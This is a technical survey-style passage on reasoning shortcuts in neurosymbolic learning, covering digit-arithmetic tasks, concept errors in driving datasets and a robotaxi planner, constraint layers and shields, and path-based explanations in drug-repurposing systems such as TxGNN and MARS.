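Developers can look for shortcuts before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the rules and training labels as a logic puzzle and use a solver to search for a second solution. If the solver finds one, another program adds constraints until only the intended solution remains. The search is reliable but can be slow. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every task.

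A quicker test would be to check that no two concepts can swap names without breaking the rules. Takemura and colleagues show that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a clock might have only the hours 0, 1 and 2, and a rule that each image shows the hour after the previous one. Swapping two hours breaks the rule, but moving every hour forward by one does not.

Symmetries like this one can help classify shortcuts, since two wrong mappings may be the same fault under different names. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found that the definition Takemura and colleagues use works only when all concepts share the same set of possible values. In CLE4EVR, a test with rendered objects, colour and shape have different numbers of values. Padding the sets of values to the same size made 90.91 percent of the pairs of solutions appear unrelated. When Xu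 allowed each attribute its own renaming, the figure was zero, so a developer using the padded version would have seen a serious problem that did not exist.

### Which shortcuts networks actually learn

The number of possible shortcuts is a poor guide to how often they occur. Xu trained networks on several arithmetic tasks and found 94 cases in which a network misread the digits but still gave the right result. In all 94, the result was 0. If one digit is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is, so misreading the other digit doesn't change the result. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved as 0 does in multiplication, the errors moved to 7.

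According to the theory, twelve other results were also open to shortcuts, but none of them produced any. Chance misreadings explain only part of the pattern. The networks averaged 9.4 of these errors per training run, while Xu would expect 6.2 if mistakes on the two digits were independent.

A network can easily learn a shortcut even when the task allows very few. Marra and colleagues describe a version of the digit task with three images and no known sums, in which the network's readings of the first two images must add up to its reading of the third. Calling every image 0 satisfies this rule, since 0 + 0 = 0. If the data include every sum up to 9, only this mapping and the correct one fit. The wrong one is very easy to learn because the network's output doesn't need to depend on the images.

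A network can also learn nothing from a rule because the rule's condition is never met. Takemura and Inoue removed all the labels for the digit 6 and replaced them with the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9. It then receives no penalty and never learns what a 6 looks like.

Takemura and Inoue report that both kinds of failure are significantly less common when each network output is tied to a single logical statement than in methods that spread probability over many possibilities. The alternative mappings still exist. The survey proves that designs with the same rule, data and possible network mappings have the same clear-cut shortcuts, but the design can influence which solution training reaches.

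### Assuming that concepts are independent

The usual DeepProbLog program multiplies the probabilities of the two digits, as in 0.8 × 0.6. This treats the readings as independent, which can make the network overconfident.

Suppose the sum is 5 and nothing in the data shows whether the images are "2 and 3" or "3 and 2". A prediction that reflected this uncertainty would give each pair a probability of one half, and the sum would always be 5. But a network that predicts the digits separately can express this uncertainty only by giving each image an even chance of being a 2 or a 3. Multiplying those chances also gives "2 and 2" and "3 and 3" a probability of one quarter each, so the correct sum has a probability of only one half. If the network gives either correct-sum pair a probability of 1, the sum also has a probability of 1. Training therefore pushes the network toward certainty, even about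 the wrong digits.

Takemura and colleagues cite a more general result by van Krieken and colleagues, who conclude that the independence assumption prevents a system from representing its uncertainty about combinations of concepts, and so from detecting its own shortcuts. Marra and colleagues reply that particular models assume independence, but the field does not require it. Other systems let concepts depend on each other directly. Even in DeepProbLog, a programmer can make two concepts depend on a shared cause, for example by having the program first choose between two ways of naming the digits and then apply that choice to both images. The objection still holds for any system that predicts its concepts separately.

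Averaging several independently trained networks also helps. If half of them read the images as "2 and 3" and the other half as "3 and 2", the average gives each reading a probability of 0.5 and the sum, 5, a probability of 1. The user can then see from the disagreement that the digits are uncertain.

### Why accurate sums hide wrong digits

The network that reads 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 can still be right every time on new images of the two sums from its training. Accuracy is measured only on the sums, and the wrong digits give the same sums as the right ones. The network also complies fully with the rule of addition. The explanation it gives for a 4 and a 5 is "5 + 4 = 9", which faithfully records its calculation and is arithmetically correct.

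The fault appears only when someone uses the digits for something else. To add 3 and 4, the network would calculate 1 + 5 and output 6. To multiply 3 by 2, it would calculate 1 × 4 and output 4. Even a new task may not expose the problem, since the network would calculate 4 × 5 as 5 × 4 and still get 20.

To find the fault, someone has to compare the network's predictions for individual digits with the images. One labelled image of each digit would reveal a network that consistently misreads one of them. A cruder measure, concept collapse, checks whether the network gives different digits the same label. It would detect a network that reads both 2 and 5 as 4, but not one that only swaps 4 and 5.

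Without concept labels, developers can train several networks and compare how they read each digit. When two accurate networks disagree about a digit, at least one of them has learned the wrong concepts. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every network may have learned the same easy shortcut, such as calling every image 0.

Checking digits takes little effort because there are only ten of them and the network reads each image separately. A network that reads a whole scene at once may recognize a concept correctly in one combination of concepts but wrongly in another. In the worst case, according to the survey, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for all possible combinations, and twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 of them.

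## Driving: stopping for the right reason and obeying traffic rules

Driving comes close to this worst case, because a network has to interpret a whole street scene at once. In BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images, each frame has 21 yes-or-no concept labels. These allow 2,097,152 combinations, but the training set has only about 16,000 frames. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues used the collection to test whether reasoning shortcuts also occur beyond tasks with digits and bits.

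Each frame comes with labels for its concepts, such as an obstacle or a solid line on the left, and for the actions open to the car: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. Rules connect the concepts to the actions. For a left turn, they are:

can turn = left lane OR green light for the left turn OR car ahead turning left

cannot turn = no left lane OR obstacle on the left OR solid line on the left

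IF can turn AND NOT cannot turn, THEN turn left

Other rules exclude contradictions. The car cannot stop and move forward at once, and the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle. Marconato and colleagues chose DeepProbLog for this test because it was the only one of their three methods guaranteed to follow the rules.

### When a pedestrian counts as a red light

A simplified version of the task shows how a car can stop correctly for the wrong reason. It has two concepts, "pedestrian" and "red light", and the car must stop if either is present. If the network learns to output "red light" for both, an ordinary car using it still stops whenever it should. But an ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency if nobody is on the road, so an ambulance using the same network could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and fail to stop.

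| On the road | Network's concepts | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Goes | Goes |
| Red light | Red light | Stops | Goes |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops | Goes, but should stop |
| Both | Red light | Stops | Goes, but should stop |

The ambulance follows its rule exactly and drives at the pedestrian. Even in the ordinary car, a screen displaying the reasons for stopping would list a red light that isn't there.

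The car must stop in three of the four situations, and the network can describe each with any of three combinations of concepts that lead to stopping. All 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 resulting mappings make the ordinary car drive perfectly, but 15 of them would make the ambulance drive at a pedestrian in at least one situation.

Marconato and colleagues count 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ mappings, a 692-digit number, for the full set of rules on stopping and moving forward. The count assumes that the network could learn any mapping, so it doesn't predict how often a real network will go wrong.

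### Scores for actions and concepts

Marconato and colleagues scored predicted actions and concepts separately to measure what networks learn. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. A model that finds 60 of 100 pedestrians, and is correct in 60 percent of its detections, scores 60.

| Model | Actions | Concepts |
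|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concepts learned from labels alone, then rules | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Bottleneck model without the rules | 70.8 | 62.1 |

On its own, DeepProbLog predicts actions about as well as any model in the table, but it is by far the worst at predicting concepts. Over ten training runs, its action score barely changed (a standard deviation of 0.1 points), while its concept score varied widely (6.2 points). For some actions, the network assigned the same combination of concepts to every frame.

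Shortcuts explain only some of the errors. A network that learned its concepts entirely from labels scored only 60.3, so learning without labels accounts for about 21 of the points that DeepProbLog lost on concepts. The rest come from hard images, the limits of the network and poor labels. For instance, in many frames where a left turn was allowed, annotators had marked as absent the concepts that permit it, and every version of DeepProbLog learned to predict the same.

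Training on concept labels lowered the action score by about three points. One likely reason is that a network trained only on actions can adjust its concepts to compensate for gaps in the rules and mistakes in the labels, which it can't do if it must also match the concept labels. A developer who compared models only by action score would choose the model with the entropy term and not see that its concept score is 48.1.

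The table also gives little support to the claim that rules improve accuracy. The bottleneck model, which combines named concepts with some unnamed ones, scored within a point of DeepProbLog on actions and had the best concept score. Unlike the bottleneck model, DeepProbLog guarantees that it will never recommend stopping and moving forward at the same time.

### Remedies and the labels they need

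Labelling every concept in the BDD-OIA training set takes 21 × 16,000 = 336,000 yes-or-no judgements, compared with 64,000 for the four actions. Researchers have therefore looked for remedies that need less labelling.

The entropy term needs no extra labels. It penalizes a network that gives a concept the same value in nearly every frame:

penalty = 1 − (1/k) Σᵢ H(p(cᵢ))

Here *k* is the number of concepts, p(cᵢ) is how often the network predicts each value of concept *i* over the whole dataset, and H is the entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. On BDD-OIA, adding this penalty raised the concept score by 8.7 points without making the action predictions worse. But the penalty disappears only if the network predicts each concept in exactly half the frames. If pedestrians appear in a tenth of the frames, a correct network has an entropy of 0.47 for that concept and is still penalized.

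Marconato and colleagues tested other remedies on digits rather than driving. In one test, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs. Both digits were even in half of these pairs and odd in the other half. This left 49 mappings that gave the right sums, even though the networks read each digit separately. The researchers tried the entropy term, labels for just two digits (4 and 9), and redrawing the images. The table gives the F1 scores for the digits.

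| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Redrawing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, the three methods scored between 85 and 99 on the sums while misreading nearly every digit. Adding labels for 4 and 9 did almost nothing for two of the methods, even though only the correct mapping fits both those labels and the sums. The semantic loss scored 21.5, about what a network would get by reading only the two labelled digits correctly. The proof that two labels are enough applies to a network with a perfect training score, and training can stall long before that.

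Combinations worked much better, but none was best for all three methods. The semantic loss did best with redrawing and labels, at 61.5. It was harder to correct, probably because its separate output for the sum gives the network more freedom.

Training on an extra task can help networks learn the right concepts without any concept labels. In another test, networks were given only the digit pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. A network that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4 gets all three sums right but every digit wrong. It would get the product of 0 and 2 wrong, however, because it would calculate 1 × 1 instead of 0 × 2. DeepProbLog's digit score was 0.0 after training on sums, 37.6 after training on products and 99.8 after training on both.

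The ambulance could provide such a task for driving. If the network also had to reproduce correct ambulance decisions, only 4 of the 27 mappings in the simplified example would remain. Those four can be wrong only about whether the light is also red when a pedestrian is present, and that mistake changes neither vehicle's decision. Instead of labelling concepts, developers would have to collect recordings of ambulances and supply a correct rule for when ambulances may go.

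Changing the network's structure had the clearest effect. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on every possible pair of digits and kept the networks that solved the task almost perfectly. Among those that read both images together, 96.7 percent had learned a shortcut with DeepProbLog, 82.9 percent with the semantic loss and 100 percent with Logic Tensor Networks. With all three methods, none of the networks that read each image separately had learned one. But street scenes aren't divided into one image per concept, and the BDD-OIA network predicted its concepts together.

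In their 2026 survey, Marconato and colleagues also list prototypes, which tie a concept to a few example images, so people have to label only those images. The researchers conclude that nobody has yet found an effective remedy that avoids substantial labelling.

### Reporting doubt about a concept

If developers can't remove a shortcut, they can at least try to make the system report that a concept is ambiguous. The survey describes using ensembles or diffusion models to do this.

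An ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks, so its prediction is uncertain when they disagree, as with the digits. If one of two networks classifies the figure on the road as a pedestrian and the other as a red light, each with certainty, the average probability of a pedestrian is 0.5. Developers could have the ambulance brake whenever that probability exceeds, say, 0.05.

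Diffusion models can represent this uncertainty without a group of networks, because they don't treat the concepts as independent. They fill in the concepts over several steps, taking earlier choices into account. Once such a model has chosen "pedestrian", it can make "red light" less likely. Over many runs, it could choose each concept half the time and still stop the car every time.

Neither method needs concept labels, although an ensemble multiplies the amount of training. A model's uncertainty doesn't indicate which interpretation is correct, so someone still has to label the ambiguous cases, but they can label those first instead of all 336,000.

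### Requirements for describing a street

Another safeguard is to forbid outputs that cannot be true. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) presents 243 logical requirements for 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. The videos have boxes around road users and traffic lights. A detector must choose from 41 labels to describe what is in each box, what it is doing and where it is.

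Most of the requirements rule out two labels appearing together. For example, "NOT red OR NOT green" means that a traffic light cannot be both colours at once. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives two more examples, that a motorbike cannot be a bus and that a traffic light cannot turn left. Others link actions to road users. For example, anything crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Two require a label to be present. Every box must contain some kind of road user or traffic light, and everything except a traffic light must have a location. Together, the requirements allow only 4,985,868 of about 2.2 trillion combinations of labels.

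The 243 requirements are rules for describing the street consistently, not traffic laws, so meeting them all does not show that a car drives lawfully. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians often don't, and a detector that followed the rule would misreport those who cross elsewhere. They also left out the rule that nothing can move towards and away from the car at the same time, because some human labels broke it by mistake.

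Six detectors trained without the requirements broke at least one requirement in more than 90 percent of their predictions. More accurate detectors did not break fewer requirements. All six sometimes labelled a traffic light both red and green.

The 90 percent figure probably exaggerates how often the detectors' labels contradicted each other. A detector counts a label as present only if its score passes a threshold. If no label passes, the empty prediction breaks exactly two requirements, the ones for having a road user or traffic light and for having a location. Most predictions broke about two requirements, and at the highest threshold tested, where the fewest labels pass, 99 percent broke at least one. Many of the violations may therefore be missing labels, which can still be dangerous, rather than impossible combinations such as a light that is both red and green.

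### Penalties and constraint layers

Giunchiglia and colleagues first tried adding a penalty during training:

penalty = α Σᵢ (1 − t(rᵢ))

Here t(rᵢ) is the degree, between 0 and 1, to which the prediction satisfies requirement *i* in fuzzy logic, and α scales the penalty for violations. In Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic, if A is true to degree *a* and B to degree *b*, "A or B" is true to degree *a* + *b*, up to a maximum of 1. If a light scores 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green, "NOT red OR NOT green" is true to degree 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the penalty is 0.4α.

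The penalties often made the detectors more accurate but never reduced the number of violations significantly. One reason may be that fuzzy logic can count a requirement as met when the detector's final output violates it. If a detector gives each of the ten kinds of road user and traffic light a score of 0.1, the scores add up to 1, and the requirement to name at least one counts as fully satisfied, even though the detector names none at a threshold of 0.5.

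A constraint layer works at decision time instead. It takes the finished prediction and passes it to a solver, which must satisfy every requirement and may change the network's labels at a cost. The solver finds the cheapest set of changes. Giunchiglia and colleagues tried several ways of setting the cost, and the best was

cost of changing a label = reliability × confidence

where reliability is the detector's average precision for that label, and confidence is the score of a label it predicted as present, or 1 minus the score of one it predicted as absent. Suppose the detector is equally reliable on both colours, at 0.5. Removing "red" then costs 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and removing "green" costs 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so the solver removes "green". Problems of this kind can take impractically long in general, but here the solver needed only about a thousandth of a second.

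The next table gives the accuracy of four of the six detectors, measured as mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. A detector scores higher when it ranks right labels above wrong ones. Here, a predicted box counts as matching the true box if the area they share is at least half the area they cover together.

| Detector | Original | Penalty (Łukasiewicz) | Solver, fewest changes | Solver, weighted costs | Penalty and weighted solver |
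|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.57 | 27.41 | 27.69 | 27.86 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 31.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 31.81 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 31.02 | 29.39 | 29.82 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.47 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.56 |
| Always meets the requirements | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Making the fewest possible changes lowered accuracy slightly for every detector, because the solver did not take into account which label was more trustworthy. Weighting the changes removed that loss, so the guarantee could be had with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the penalty. The gains are small, and a developer should expect somewhat smaller ones, because Giunchiglia and colleagues reported the best result for each method after trying several values of α and of the threshold.

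A company can also add a constraint layer to a detector that it bought and cannot retrain, whereas a penalty requires access to the training process.

### What enforcement guarantees

The solver in the traffic light example removed "green" because the detector was more confident of "red". The solver compares labels only with one another, so if the light was really green and low sun had misled the detector, the corrected output would be wrong even though it meets every requirement.

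The same limit applies to enforced rules about actions. Marra and colleagues describe "shields", which check each action a system proposes and block or replace any that would break a formal rule. A shield can also operate during training, so that a car can learn to avoid collisions without first causing them. But its guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment. Suppose a car meets 10,000 pedestrians and its network detects 9,900 of them. A perfect shield stops the car for all 9,900, but the car fails to stop for the other 100. The system's records will still show complete compliance because they don't include the pedestrians the network missed.

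The network may also detect a person but give the shield the wrong symbol. DeepProbLog obeyed its rules in every BDD-OIA frame, although its concept score was 39.4. Mathematical verification doesn't solve this problem because, according to the 2026 survey, a tool that tests whether a car always stops for pedestrians relies on the network's own concept of a pedestrian. In the ambulance example, such a tool could correctly prove that the ambulance always stops when the network outputs "pedestrian", even if the network labels some real pedestrians as something else.

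When full guarantees aren't possible, Marra and colleagues suggest weaker ones, such as limits on the probability of a violation or guarantees that hold only under stated operating conditions. For a car, these would have to include measured error rates for the planner's concepts. Developers can also add a safety system that doesn't depend on those concepts, such as an emergency brake that reacts to anything too close. In a test by the robotaxi company Motional, a backup of this kind stopped the car when its main planner would not have.

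### A robotaxi that decides through named concepts

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and researchers from MIT and Motional tested it on a real car. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers inserted CW-Net into the middle of an existing planner, the network that chooses the car's path. CW-Net turns the planner's internal summary of the scene into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", which the last part of the planner must use to choose the path.

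This makes CW-Net a concept bottleneck model. It contains no written traffic rules, so it can help explain a decision but cannot guarantee a lawful one. The researchers trained it on 130 million labelled scenes, about 8,000 times the number of training frames in BDD-OIA. They also trained it to copy the original planner's decisions. In Motional's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) reports that CW-Net's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1 percent.

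In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle, although there was none. The explanation was faithful because the "stopped vehicle" concept did influence the decision, but it misdescribed the road. Anyone in the car could see that no vehicle was there, so this error was much easier to catch than a wrong skin feature in a melanoma diagnosis.

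The display can't show why the concept appeared. The network may have mistaken something else for a vehicle, or its "stopped vehicle" score may be affected by concept leakage, as the scores for birds and knees were.

In another test, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver reasonably concluded that the planner was responding to the cyclist. The display showed that it was not. MIT News reports that the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and that the car stopped only because its emergency braking took over. Tomov adds that the car as a whole had detected the cyclist correctly, but the experimental planner did not base its decisions on that detection. The driver became more cautious around cyclists as a result.

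This case also shows a limit to what CW-Net can explain. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but here the backup system braked without any concept in the planner triggering it. The driver had to infer the real cause from the absence of a concept. The cause would have been clear if the display had also shown when the backup system took over.

The road tests used an early, experimental planner with known gaps, so they are weak evidence of how often Motional's current cars make such mistakes. However, a driver in those tests did use an explanation to correct a false belief about the car. In larger online studies with driving situations recorded in Las Vegas, explanations also made participants significantly better at predicting what the car would do. Predicting the car's behavior is a stronger test than the one in the loan study, where volunteers only had to read a tree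 correctly. But the online participants did not have to take control of a moving car in time, which is part of a safety driver's job.

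## Finding new uses for drugs: predictions explained by paths in a knowledge graph

Only laboratory tests and clinical trials can show whether a drug works for a predicted use. Some prediction programs therefore explain their predictions with paths through a knowledge graph, for example from a drug to a gene it acts on and then to a disease. Researchers can use these paths to decide which predictions to test, but they need to know whether a path makes biological sense and whether it influenced the prediction.

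### Predicting a missing link

Suppose a graph contains one drug, two proteins and one disease, joined by three facts. The drug inhibits protein A, protein A activates protein B, and protein B contributes to the disease. The graph has no direct link between the drug and the disease. Link prediction means estimating whether such a missing link should exist.

An embedding method gives every node a list of numbers and adjusts them until known links score higher than other pairs. One common formula is

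p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σₖ hₖ · wₖ · gₖ))

where *h* is the drug's list, *g* is the disease's list and *w* holds the weights for the relation "treats". If the drug has the numbers 1 and 2, the disease 1 and 1, and the weights are 1 and 0.5, the sum is 2 and the predicted probability is 0.88. The proteins may have influenced these numbers during training, but nobody can tell that by reading them.

A rule-based method derives the link through named steps:

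IF a drug inhibits protein X AND X activates protein Y AND Y contributes to a disease, THEN the drug treats the disease

Chiatti and colleagues cite AnyBURL, a program that learns such rules from the graph. If 200 drug–disease pairs in a larger graph fit this rule and 50 of them are known treatments, the rule is right at least a quarter of the time. A researcher can see why the program proposed a drug, but the proposal is still a guess. Path-based methods also produce named steps by searching the graph for a route from the drug to the disease.

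### How TxGNN ranks drugs

*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) introduced TxGNN, an embedding method with a separate module for explanations. It uses PrimeKG, a graph whose 123,527 nodes include 17,080 diseases, 7,957 drugs, and many genes and symptoms. Ninety-two percent of the diseases have no approved drug.

TxGNN is a graph neural network, which computes each node's numbers from those of its neighbours. In each round,

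new hᵢ = old hᵢ + Σᵣ average of (Wᵣ · hⱼ) over the neighbours j that relation r links to i

where Wᵣ holds the learned weights for one kind of relation, such as "drug targets gene". After one round, a disease's numbers depend on its genes. After two, they also depend on the drugs that target those genes. TxGNN first learns to predict links of every kind. It then concentrates on links between drugs and diseases, and scores each pair with the formula above.

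Little-studied diseases have few neighbours, so TxGNN borrows from similar diseases. It counts the genes, symptoms and other neighbours that two diseases share, averages the numbers of the most similar diseases, and mixes this average with the disease's own numbers:

mixed h = c · h(similar) + (1 − c) · h(own), with c = 0.7 · exp(−0.7n) + 0.2

Here *n* is the number of links of the relevant kind that the disease already has. Similar diseases supply 90 percent of the mix when the disease has no such links and 22 percent when it has five.

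### Tests on diseases with no known treatment

Huang and colleagues first hid random drug–disease pairs but left other treatments for the same diseases in the training data. TxGNN scored 0.913 out of 1 for ranking true pairs above false ones, and the best of eight competitors scored 0.873. This test is fairly easy because a model that has learned that an antidepressant treats depression can predict that it also treats obsessive–compulsive disorder.

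The researchers then hid every treatment for the test diseases, and TxGNN beat the next-best method by 19 percent. In the hardest test, they removed all treatments for a whole group of related diseases, such as autoimmune diseases, along with some other facts about those diseases. Across nine groups, TxGNN's lead in predicting treatments averaged 25.7 percent but ranged from 0.5 to 59.3 percent. These percentages are relative improvements in a ranking score, not increases in the number of diseases for which TxGNN found a working drug.

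TxGNN's new suggestions can't be checked against known answers, so Huang and colleagues compared them with the records of 1.27 million patients in the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. They measured how strongly each drug was associated with each disease by the log odds ratio. The average was 2.26 for TxGNN's top new suggestion, 1.09 for the bottom half of its list, and 2.92 for approved treatments. Doctors therefore seem to prescribe many of the top suggestions already. But a prescription doesn't prove that the drug helped, and it may have been written for another condition that often accompanies the disease.

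### How TxGNN's explanations are made

Huang and colleagues train the explanation module after the predictor is finished. For each link, the module either keeps the message that passes along it or replaces the message with a learned filler. Training rewards the module for removing as many links as possible while keeping each prediction close to the original. The remaining links form the paths that users see.

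The predictor's score barely changed, from 0.890 to 0.886, when the predictor used only the 14.9 percent of links that the module rated important. The score fell to 0.628 when it used only the other 85.1 percent. This is good evidence that the selected links contain most of the information the predictor needs.

These scores are weaker evidence about any single path because they are averages over many predictions and many links. A clinician may read a path that contributed little to the prediction compared with others. The masks also act only on messages between neighbours in the graph, not on the later step that mixes in information from similar diseases. For a disease with no known treatment, that step supplies most of the numbers that represent the disease.

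A path may also not show whether a drug would help or harm. TxGNN's top suggestion for Kleefstra syndrome, a rare developmental disorder, was the sleeping pill zolpidem. The path ran through the gene GABRG2, on which zolpidem acts. A sedative seems a poor choice for patients whose brains are already underactive, and the same path could have been read as a warning. After seeing the prediction, Huang and colleagues found reports in the medical literature that zolpidem sometimes has the opposite effect and temporarily awakens underactive neurons. The suggestion is worth investigating because of those reports, which the path did not include.

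### What twelve experts made of the paths

Huang and colleagues asked five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists to judge 16 of TxGNN's predictions, 12 of which were correct. The participants saw some predictions with only a confidence score and others with both a score and explanatory paths. The researchers varied the order, which the melanoma studies did not do.

| | Without paths | With paths |
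|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 54.2% | 79.2% |
| Time per prediction | 18.4 s | 58.3 s |
| Confidence (1–5) | 2.4 | 3.5 |

The gain in accuracy was large, though with so few people it was only just statistically significant (P = 0.044). Eleven of the twelve agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable.

However, a person who accepted every prediction would have been right 75 percent of the time. The published figures fit 96 judgements in each condition, of which 52 were correct without paths and 76 with paths. If three quarters of the predictions in each condition were correct, accepting all of them would have given 72 correct judgements. The experts could have reached 76 by accepting 70 of the 72 correct predictions and rejecting only 6 of the 24 wrong ones, or by accepting 54 correct predictions and rejecting 22 wrong ones. The overall accuracy does not distinguish between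 these cases, and only the second would show that the experts had learned to recognize bad predictions.

The experts also spent three times as long on predictions with paths, so some of the benefit may have come from thinking longer. The study did not test whether the paths were the reasons for TxGNN's predictions. The researchers could have tested this by showing some participants equally plausible paths that the module had rejected. If those paths had helped just as much, the benefit would have come from seeing relevant biology rather than from learning how TxGNN worked.

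### Since TxGNN

Later systems have added other kinds of evidence to the graph. *CellAwareGNN* builds on TxGNN by adding data about individual cells. *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (Wei, Day and colleagues, 2026) introduced DrugKLM, which combines embeddings trained on PrimeKG with a language model. The language model lists the mechanisms behind a disease, proposes drugs that act on them, and weighs the evidence for each candidate.

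On 13 diseases, ten of them cancers, DrugKLM found 78 percent of known treatments and TxGNN found 61 percent. Finding known treatments is a limited test of discovery, because many of them are probably in PrimeKG and in the text used to train the language model. It also doesn't test TxGNN on diseases without treatments, which it was mainly designed for.

Wei and colleagues also had specialists review each system's 30 highest-ranked drugs for five cancers. TxGNN more often favoured older chemotherapies such as lomustine, which have many links in the graph because doctors have used them widely. DrugKLM gave more weight to drugs that target a particular cancer's mechanism.

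DrugKLM's scores were weakly related to gene activity associated with longer survival (a correlation of −0.15 with the risk of death), while TxGNN's scores showed no such relationship. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model's free-form reasoning, which is the hardest step to trace, with fixed scoring criteria, the relationship weakened more than when they removed any one source of evidence.

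### How MARS searches for a mechanism

TxGNN selects paths after making a prediction, whereas MARS reaches its answer by following a path. DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues (2024) designed MARS to find a drug's mechanism of action, the chain of molecular events that produces its effect. For example, cortisone acetate activates a receptor that reduces the activity of COX, a protein involved in inflammation.

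Their graph, MoA-net, has 300 drugs, 9,301 proteins and 86 biological processes, such as inflammation. A program called an agent starts at a drug and takes up to four steps along the graph's links. In training, it receives

reward = hit + hit · λ · Σᵢ wᵢ · matchᵢ

where *hit* is 1 if the path ends at a process the drug is known to affect, and *matchᵢ* is 1 if the path follows rule *i*. There are six rules, which all lead from the drug through one to three proteins to the process. With λ = 10 and a rule weight of 0.5, a correct path that follows the rule earns 6, while any other correct path earns 1.

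Earlier systems fixed the rule weights in advance. MARS starts them all at 0.5 and updates them during training:

new w = w + 2αw · (μ − 1) / (μ + 1)

Here μ compares how often a rule's pairs of consecutive steps appear in successful paths with how often they would appear if all pairs were equally common, and α controls the size of the change. If μ is 3 and α is 0.1, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.55. Because μ is based on pairs of steps, a long rule can gain weight before the agent has ever completed it.

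### Right answers without a mechanism

Most of the agent's successful paths followed no rule, even though following one earned a larger reward. They went from the drug to a process, then to a second drug, then to another process. For example, if two drugs both reduce inflammation and the second also reduces fever, the agent would predict that the first reduces fever too. The prediction may well be true, but the path contains no protein and therefore no mechanism. Such paths are also useless for a new compound whose effects nobody has measured.

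DeLong and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, like a network that gets the right sum from the wrong digits. The rule weights helped them find the cause. Rules with several protein-to-protein steps had the lowest weights, because these links make up 90 percent of the graph and the agent rarely completed a path through them. A protein has about 19 partners on average, so there are about 350 possible routes over two steps. A path through a second drug is much easier to complete because it always ends at one of only 86 processes.

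The researchers then shuffled the graph's links but kept the number of links at each node the same. The agent's scores hardly changed, so its accuracy had depended largely on how many links each node had, rather than on which facts were true.

To make the proteins easier to search, DeLong and colleagues cut the protein-to-protein links from 86,786 to 10,000, removing those between the best-connected proteins first. The next table gives the results on this smaller graph. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first right answer, averaged over all the questions. If the right answers to three questions come first, second and tenth, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.53.

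| System | All predictions | Only predictions that follow a rule |
|---|---|---|
| MINERVA (no rules) | 0.450 | 0.137 |
| PoLo (fixed rule weights) | 0.387 | 0.198 |
| MARS | 0.395 | 0.535 |

MARS now followed the rules much more successfully, even though the shortcut was still available, and shuffling the links sharply lowered its scores. It also recovered the known mechanism for all 33 drug–process pairs that had one on record. But MARS keeps every successful path as a possible mechanism, so the known one may have been among several for a given pair. The test also left out pairs that the trimmed graph no longer connected within four steps. MINERVA, which has no rules, was still better overall at predicting a drug's effects.

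A path through a second drug isn't always a mistake. DeLong and colleagues point out that similarity between drugs can be real evidence, unlike a misread digit, which is plainly wrong. However, this similarity isn't evidence of how a drug works.

### From a plausible path to the reason for a prediction

In a large graph, a path between a drug and a disease is very weak evidence that the drug treats the disease. Nodes in PrimeKG have at least 65 links on average, so a typical node has about 65³, or 275,000, three-step routes leading from it, more than twice the number of nodes in the graph. Many of these routes end at the same nodes, but short paths must still connect most drugs to many diseases they do not treat.

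A path can be plausible and match a rule the designers supplied even if the rule didn't cause the prediction. PoLo, the system that MARS extends, originally rewarded its agent for using a rule about side effects: if two drugs cause the same side effect and one treats a disease, the other may treat it too. The agent used this pattern more than any other, and PoLo's developers took this as confirmation that the rules guided it. When DeLong and colleagues removed the rule and retrained PoLo, the agent still used the pattern most, and its score was 0.431, compared with 0.402 in the original study.

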